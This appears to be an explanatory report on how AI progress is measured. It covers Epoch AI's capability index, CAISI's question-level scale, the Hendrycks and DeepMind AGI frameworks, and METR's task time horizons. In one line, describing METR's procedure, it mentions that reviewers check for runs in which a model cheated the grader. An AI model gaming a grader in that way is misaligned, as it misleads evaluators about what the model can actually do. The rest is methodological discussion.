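ARC-AGI separates models with an ECI near 145 better than WeirdML does. It is nearly useless for much stronger models, because a model with an ECI of 165 is already expected to score 98% on it, compared with 83% on WeirdML.

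Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks has a similar effect to setting weights by hand, even though this method doesn't require anyone to do so. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight without adding information. The live index counts FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 as separate benchmarks, so FrontierMath probably has more influence than it would as a single benchmark.

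The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and collects other results from outside leaderboards. For older tests such as GSM8K and WinoGrande, it uses developer-reported scores, which help place the older models. Before fitting, it adjusts the scores for guessing and known errors. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end reveal little about capability.

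Because Epoch AI picks the best setting separately for each benchmark, a model's ECI may combine a maximum-effort score on one test with a medium-effort score on another. A customer might not get that level of overall performance from any single setting.

Developers can also bias the index by reporting only flattering results or by training their models to do well on popular tests. Epoch AI's own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce the effect of selective reporting, but training for the tests is harder to correct for. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models. If they do, the index understates the closed models' lead.

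### The current leaders

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores in November, as Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, notes. The most recent full table with uncertainty ranges uses data from 1 September, before either came out. In that table, Epoch AI lists these four models at the top:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
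| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

The four are within 1.5 points of each other and each interval is about 6 points wide, so the table isn't enough to tell which is best. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, 6 points is about five months of progress. Epoch AI calculated the intervals for an earlier version of the fit, by repeating the calculation on 500 resampled versions of the data.

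Overlapping intervals can make a comparison look less certain than it is. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its distance from them. If the fit places the hardest tests too high or too low on the scale, the scores of all four leading models will be off in the same direction, and their order might not change.

More data usually narrows the interval around a model's estimated capability. LLaMA-65B, from early 2023, has an interval more than 12 points wide. Qwen3-Max has an estimate of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, so its true position could be well below GPT-5 or well above it.

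### How well one number predicts the scores

If a single capability underlies the scores, the formula should reproduce them. Ho and colleagues measure this with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. It averages 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. If a benchmark's scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the typical error would be about 13 points at an R² of 0.71 and about 11 points at 0.81.

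An 11-point error is impressive for one number per model, but it is too large for many of the comparisons people want to make, since most gaps between rival models on a leaderboard are smaller. The test is also fairly lenient because the scores being predicted were used in the fit.

Comparing the benchmarks directly gives a similar result. Epoch AI calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories. So a model that does well at mathematics usually does well at coding too.

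Part of that agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose six models came out over three years, two each year. From oldest to newest, one test ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, with 6 the best, and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. The tests order every pair of models from the same year differently, but their rank correlation is 0.83 because both put each year's models above those of the year before. Epoch AI acknowledges this effect. One of its benchmarks has results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 through Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart the same way.

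The single scale is therefore more reliable for measuring progress over several years than for choosing between two models released in the same month.

### Why new tests look too hard

The fit is least reliable for new benchmarks that almost no model can do, because a single low score can't determine both a test's slope and its difficulty. Suppose a model with a capability of 2.5 scores 3% on a new test. If the test's slope is 4, its difficulty is about 3.4, and the best models, improving at 0.55 units a year, would reach 50% in 1.6 years. If the slope is 2, the difficulty is about 4.2, and they would take 3.2 years.

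Adding several more models that score between 1% and 4% on a test wouldn't help much in estimating its difficulty, because they would all be on the flat bottom of the S-curve. Ho and colleagues think the fit tends to place such tests too high on the scale, so their difficulty is probably overestimated as well as uncertain. A forecast that relies on those estimates will tend to predict that models will take longer to master the tests than they do.

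The problem shrinks once some models score in the middle range, where the curve is steep enough for its slope to be estimated. But the fit estimates all parameters together, so revising one test's difficulty can also change the ECI of models that nobody has retested.

### "Claudiness"

Because every slope in the one-number formula is positive, the formula predicts that a more capable model will have a higher expected score on *every* benchmark. Specialized models don't fit this prediction, and Ho and colleagues found some by looking at residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores.

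On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of identifying where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for such patterns across all the tests at once. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation.

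The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its listed weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond, as we would expect if it measured a general capability. The second component had positive weights for tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights for tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness."

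The second component, Claudiness, is only borderline significant compared with what random data would produce, and the rest look like noise. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores from similar models, which may have made the data look tidier than they are. But Claudiness matches what people already believed about Anthropic's priorities, so it is probably a real but small effect.

Why one dimension explains so much is a more important question for AGI. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds:

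- In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer that improves it gets a model that is better at everything.
- In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one and the scores rise together anyway.

Benchmark scores would look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds, but the two would differ on tasks that nobody has measured or trained for. A model with a higher ECI should be better at those tasks too in the deep world, but it might not be in the contingent world, where automating a new kind of job would take specific training for that job.

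Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't automatically make Claude exceptional at mathematics. The large sums developers spend on specialized training data also provide some evidence for it, though that training might generalize well to other tasks.

One possible test is to check whether a benchmark that measures something unusual correlates with general capability. ARC-AGI-3 looks like a candidate, since even the best models failed it when it launched. But benchmarks on which top models do badly tend to attract attention, so the famous ones are a biased sample. Outsiders also don't know what a given model was trained on, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual for it.

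Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. These indexes show the strengths of specialized models, which may score low on the general index.

### Four axes, with people on the scale

A single capability scale describes people even less well than it describes AI models. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, so a single score that ranks either most people or these models higher will mispredict which group does better on one of the tests.

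A 2026 extension of ECI therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and includes nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts. With g as the score from guessing, the expected score is:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The weights a₁ to a₄ set how much each ability counts on that benchmark, and d is the weighted sum of abilities that gives a score halfway between guessing and 100%. Suppose a puzzle test has a weight of 2 on the first ability, a science test has a weight of 2 on the second, and d, g and all other weights are 0. A person with abilities of 1 and −1 would get 88% on the puzzles and 12% on the science, and a model with abilities of −1 and 1 would get the reverse. Because the abilities add up, a strong one can make up for a weak one on a test that uses both.

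The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most. The results were:

- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning.** The best models are ahead of every human level. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the best model scored 94.6% and human experts scored 81.2%. Tests like this reward broad recall, which no single person can match, so the result says little about who is better at doing science.
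- **Agentic capabilities**, meaning long tasks with tools. The best models reached the level of a skilled generalist around summer 2026.
- **Fluid intelligence**, meaning abstract puzzles. The best models have probably passed the average person but not the experts.
- **Legacy question answering.** People appear to be ahead, but only because nobody has run these old tests on recent models.

The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-axis version did, which is a tougher test than the R² values above. Some of the improvement presumably comes from the human test-takers, who are the hardest to place on one axis, so the improvement doesn't show that describing AI models alone takes four axes.

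Extra axes also need far more data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs at first produced different axes. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as less expert people on every axis and that new models in a family usually improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, with the best models still below the average person on fluid intelligence. The general distinction between kinds of ability is convincing, but the exact human comparisons aren't settled.

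### CAISI's question-by-question scale

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built its own index, which uses answers to individual questions instead of benchmark averages. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks and this formula:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of one question. This is called a one-parameter model because each question has a difficulty but no slope of its own. CAISI chose it because it was simple and predicted results well. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field, so adding another mathematics test wouldn't make mathematics count for more. This avoids one of ECI's weaknesses, but equal weights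 are still a human judgment, as they are on the Artificial Analysis index.

CAISI reports capability in points similar to Elo ratings, where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance.

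The gap looks smaller in ordinary benchmark scores. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%, which gives GPT-5.5 4.5 times the odds of success. Average scores understate the gap because many questions are too easy or too hard to separate the models. Suppose DeepSeek has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly on half of a test and a 5% chance on the other half. With 14 times the odds on every question, GPT-5.5 would have a 99.6% chance on the first half and about 43% on the second. DeepSeek would score 50% overall and GPT-5.5 would score 71%, which is only 2.5 times the odds.

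Question-level data can also reduce testing costs. Once CAISI knows how hard each question is, it can run a model on only some of them and estimate the full score, as it did for DeepSeek on a set of hacking challenges. Ho and colleagues would have liked to use question-level data, but many benchmarks only have averages available. CAISI can use it because CAISI runs the tests itself, with the same harness and budgets for every model.

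The drawback is that 35 models are very few test-takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard tools were developed for human testing, while AI data has fewer test-takers, far more questions, and abilities that may be skewed or clustered. If 10 of 35 models solve a question, its success rate is 29%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If none solve it, we can tell that the question is hard but not how hard. Errors in these difficulty estimates partly cancel when a model has answered hundreds of questions, so the capability scores should be more reliable than the estimated difficulty of any one question.

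CAISI and Epoch AI reach similar conclusions about the two Chinese models that CAISI examined. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, and they score 149.2 and 150 in Epoch AI's September table. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 in overall capability, and their ECI scores are 152.0 and 153.3. The two indexes share several benchmarks but use different formulas and weights, so this agreement is good evidence that neither result depends on the details of the fit.

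The estimated lag depends much more on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, on benchmarks it selected, V4 matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, included private ones, and found a lag of about eight months. The lag also varies by field. On a separate CAISI scale for cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months after GPT-5.2.

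## Scoring AI against a map of human abilities

A capability index can only reflect the abilities its benchmarks test. If none of them tests whether a model can remember last week's conversation, a model that can't may still rank first. One way to avoid such gaps is to start from a list of human abilities and test a model on each one.

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than 30 coauthors proposed such a list in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." They divide this standard into ten abilities worth 10% each, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

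### Where the ten abilities come from

The list is adapted from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. The theory grew out of a century of research using factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose scores on a vocabulary test and a general-knowledge test correlate at 0.7, but both correlate at only 0.2 with scores on a test of crossing out matching symbols quickly. The first two tests probably draw on a shared ability, and the third on a different one.

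The theory arranges abilities in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom (Fourati, 2025, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*). Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme. Hendrycks and his coauthors took most of their ten abilities from the middle level. One of the coauthors, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, is a leading writer on the theory.

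| Ability | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Know basic science, history and culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Rearrange a short list, follow a long film | 2% | 4% |
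| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Rotate shapes mentally, read a clock | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, keep a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Read, calculate and react quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The proposal specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to train for than an ordinary benchmark, but also harder to reproduce, because two graders may arrive at different totals.

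### How a model earns points

Induction, or working out a rule from examples, accounts for 4 of the 10 points for reasoning. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker sees a grid of shapes with one missing and has to work out which shape completes the pattern. Hendrycks and his coauthors have two private sets of these puzzles, each in two forms, one with pictures and one with verbal descriptions. For each form, they find the model's average percentile compared with people and convert it into points:

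- Below the 50th percentile, the model gets nothing.
- From the 50th percentile up to the 90th, it gets 1 point.
- At the 90th percentile or above, it gets 2 points.

A model at the 95th percentile on the descriptions and the 40th on the pictures would therefore get 2 points out of 4. GPT-5 also got 2, possibly for the same reason. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that top models beat most people on the descriptions but do worse than most people on the pictures. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, thinks the models mainly have trouble seeing. When an engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, the models' scores fell sharply. If Khoja is right, GPT-5 lost some of its reasoning points because of poor vision.

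Many of the other tests are pass-or-fail, which hides progress. To get any points for visual reasoning, a model has to score above 80% on each of five benchmarks. On part of one of them, a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, and people scored 88.9%. GPT-5 got no points for its improvement over GPT-4o.

A model can also improve a lot without raising its total score. It gets 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements) if it makes them on fewer than 5% of the questions in the SimpleQA test, and none otherwise. GPT-5's rate was over 30%, so cutting it to 6% would add nothing to the total.

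### The missing memory

GPT-5's most serious gap was in long-term memory storage, where it scored zero. In these tests, the model receives some information, goes through 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then has to use the information in a new session. It might have to repeat a phone number, explain the plot of a 3,000-word story, or encrypt a message with a cipher it learned earlier. It also has to follow a user's preferences, such as always using the Oxford comma, without a reminder.

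Because the test takes place in a new session, a model can't pass by keeping everything in its context window, the text it can read at one time. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this kind of workaround a "capability contortion," because it uses a strength in one ability to make up for a weakness in another. A long context window can hold an entire codebase, but they argue that this approach takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last days or weeks.

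Khoja and Hiscott think memory storage will need a breakthrough about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of GPT-5's other gaps.

Scores for 2026 models would help test that prediction, but the website for *A Definition of AGI* lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5 when run in an agent harness, especially on memory. Such a harness can let a model save notes in one session and read them in the next. The rules for the memory tests forbid external tools and give internet search as the example, so it isn't clear whether they allow a product's built-in notebook. Allowing it could raise a model's score by up to 10 points.

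GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3, one of 2026's most publicized advances, would barely affect the total score. The definition relates that benchmark to adaptation, the ability to notice that a rule has changed and find the new one. Adaptation is worth 1 point out of 100, and the test for it is a card-sorting task.

### What an average hides

The AGI score is the arithmetic mean of ten ability scores, so a model can make up for a complete lack of one ability by doing well in others. Fourati objects that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every essential ability. The score's creators also warn that a model with a total of 90% but a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

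Fourati's alternative uses the generalized mean, which has an adjustable exponent p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ:

Mₚ = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n ]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and at p = 0, where the formula itself doesn't work, its limit is the geometric mean. Take a model that scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four abilities:

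- Arithmetic mean: (90 + 90 + 90 + 10) ÷ 4 = 70
- Geometric mean: (90 × 90 × 90 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 52
- Harmonic mean: 4 ÷ (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10) = 30

A model that scored 70 on all four would get 70 by every method.

Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. On this coherence-based measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. For GPT-5, he used a slightly different set of scores, which total 58%.

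The 24% figure depends heavily on how the formula treats zeros. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. His results match a floor of 0.0001%. No memory test could distinguish a model with 0.0001% of an ability from one with 1%, but with GPT-5's published scores, a floor of 0.0001% gives a coherence score of about 23% and a floor of 1% gives about 36%.

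Fourati also argues that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles.

The right kind of average depends on the work. A model can proofread single documents without long-term memory, so its strengths matter more than that gap. Managing a project for three months requires nearly every ability, so the harmonic mean or even the lowest score is probably a better guide than the arithmetic mean.

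The choice of score also affects how large an improvement appears. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 30% of the available points, its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 54%.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind published its own map in March 2026, as a follow-up to its Levels of AGI. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list eight basic faculties:

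- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

They plan to give a system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, the system's result is the percentage of these people it outperforms. They would report each faculty's result separately instead of adding the results into a total. For example, a system might outperform 97% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning.

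Burnell and colleagues criticize existing proposals, including the Hendrycks definition, for lacking robust comparisons with people. This criticism of the Hendrycks definition is fair, because its pass marks come from a mixture of school exams, AI benchmarks and psychological tests, and are not all based on the performance of the same group of people.

But DeepMind's plan needs tests that didn't exist when it came out, and the only profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. To get some of the tests built, the company ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. One entrant, Lothian (2026), explains in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* that existing benchmarks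 don't separate recall from reasoning, so it's hard to tell whether a model is solving a new problem or matching it to its training data.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) gives an example of such tests. Its five main tasks cover the contest's five faculties with 452 items, and a sixth task came out of the contest. The part on executive functions has 43 items on holding back a tempting response, 25 on switching between tasks and 20 on coping with changes of format. Each item also measures how well the model monitors its own performance.

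The contest results were due on 1 June. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one of the four grand prizes went to an entry that critics called "blatant AI slop." This is an opinion article on a site about software tools, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the winning tests. Even excellent tests would need results from a representative sample of people before anyone could use them to build a profile.

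### Whether a map of people fits machines

Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree, no matter how important it is. A map made this way could therefore leave out an ability that all people have and machines lack.

Consistency on easy questions may be an example. Almost any adult who can answer a simple everyday question today can answer it again tomorrow, so there is little reason for an intelligence test to measure this. AI models are less dependable. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of 544 simple prompts that tests whether models get such questions right every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

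DeepMind's map of faculties is less vulnerable to this problem because it also draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. A patient who can no longer form new memories after a brain injury reveals an ability that healthy people take for granted.

A test result may also mean something different for a machine than for a person. People who do well on Raven's matrices tend to do well on many other mental tasks, so a short test is quite informative about them. Hendrycks and his coauthors accept that this may not be true of AI, and they treat the matrices as a measure of abstract reasoning, not as a strong sign of overall intelligence. They still use a map of human abilities because, they argue, people are the only existing example of general intelligence.

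Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and that machines will probably turn out to have cognitive processes people lack. They describe their list as a starting point.

These objections weaken the total score more than the individual results. GPT-5 fails to remember things between sessions, whether or not the theory behind the test applies to machines. But the claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI holds only if the ten abilities are the right ones for a machine and nothing important is missing.

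The two groups also seem to disagree about whether a workaround counts as an ability. DeepMind's framework measures what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. It covers the whole system, including built-in tools, so a model that saved notes and used them well could score highly on memory. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The whole-system approach is more useful for predicting what work AI can do, because an employer would be buying the tools along with the model.

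### Equal weights and the 100% mark

Hendrycks and his coauthors weight abilities equally to reward breadth and because, they say, nobody knows which abilities matter most in AI. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. Burnell and colleagues, for instance, leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware, though they want testers to measure it separately. Dropping speed would raise GPT-5's AGI score from 57% to 60%, and counting memory storage twice would lower it to 52%. Switching to Fourati's average would change the score much more than either.

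The weights are also less equal than they look. In addition to the 10 points for visual processing, 6 of the working memory points and 2 of the induction points involve images. Vision therefore affects at least 18 of the 100 points, and improving it could raise several scores at once.

The choice of weights and generalized mean doesn't matter at a score of 100%, because a model needs full marks for every ability to reach it. The choice does matter at lower thresholds, such as the 95% in a forecast by Khoja. He gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model could reach 95% with full marks on nine abilities and half marks on memory storage. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast.

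Most well-educated adults would score below 100%. Full marks for science require the top grade in at least two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American high school students take for college credit. Full marks for mathematics require multivariable calculus, and full marks for induction require a place in the top 10% on both forms of the puzzles. One point depends on generating a short, natural-looking video. Hendrycks and his coauthors reply that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not simply someone with a college degree. An AI could therefore match a typical well-educated adult, and so arguably satisfy the definition as worded, while scoring well below 100%.

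DeepMind's approach has a milder version of the same problem. A system that beats the median person on all ten faculties does something few people could do. If the ten abilities were unrelated, about 1 person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be 1 in 11.

Even an AI that scores 100% may not be able to automate all work. The AGI score leaves out physical skills and the specialized knowledge that particular jobs require, and Hendrycks and his coauthors say it doesn't directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI," for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

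## Measuring AI by the length of tasks it can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. This unit is easier to picture than an AGI score: an employer can't tell from a score of 57% what work a model could take over. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

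### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts results, describes the procedure it used until its latest set of tasks:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a second's work to about 30 hours. Each has to be one coherent piece of work, so 1,000 separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.
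2. It pays skilled people, with an average of about five years' relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (√(1 × 4)).
3. It runs the model six times on each task and marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated the grader.
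4. It fits an S-curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for people, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. It is the same logistic curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, but with human time in place of estimated difficulty. With h = 2 hours and β = 0.86, it gives these chances:

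| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is 120 minutes × 0.25^(1/0.86), or about 24 minutes. With a steeper curve (β = 2), it would be an hour, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability.

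To fit the curve, a program looks for the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. Many of METR's tasks are similar, so METR groups its tasks into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR estimates the margin of error by drawing new sets of task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve to each set. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

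### From one hour to 27

The 2025 paper used about 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released shortly before the paper, had a horizon of about an hour. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is equivalent to growing about 3.3-fold a year.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR reran 14 models, and some of their horizons changed a lot:

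| Model | Original horizon | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and chance. It had also switched harnesses, but this barely changed the time horizons of the three models it tested on the new tasks in both harnesses (116 and 119 minutes for o3).

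Older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR reused its old results for the earliest models.

The two versions are not independent measurements, because they share 155 tasks, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. The match between their long-run trends is therefore not very reassuring, and the one-fifth difference between their recent trends is a little worrying.

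In February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its measurements, with a horizon of about 12 hours. A month earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative."

METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite.

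A new suite of harder tasks followed on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The 27-hour figure is close to Cotra's original guess, although her guess was about the old tasks.

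The new doubling time of about 110 days is shorter than version 1.1's figure for models since 2023 but longer than its figure for models since 2024. It isn't enough on its own to show that progress sped up during 2026, because the estimate depends heavily on the tasks and the starting date.

### What a time horizon doesn't mean

A model's time horizon describes how long tasks take people. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work alone for 12 hours. Huxiu appears to mistake the horizon for the model's own working time when it says that GPT-6 can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate.

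A model with an eight-hour horizon also can't necessarily do a day's work at a job. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times start with little background, much like new hires or freelancers. If a freelancer needs four hours for a repair that the software's regular maintainer could make in one, METR counts it as a four-hour task, but a model that makes the repair saves the maintainer only an hour. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can grade.

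The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and it can hide large differences between them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. An employer who reruns a failed task will therefore often get another failure, but someone who learns which tasks a model can do may get a success rate well above 50% by giving it only those.

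Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, discusses further misreadings in a January 2026 note for METR. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. On the example curve with a two-hour horizon, the 98% horizon is about 78 seconds. Kwa also points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix.

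The 78-second figure is only an extrapolation from the formula. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon properly. That is more than it had for all lengths combined in version 1.1. Almost all of the tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if even 2% were impossible to pass, METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

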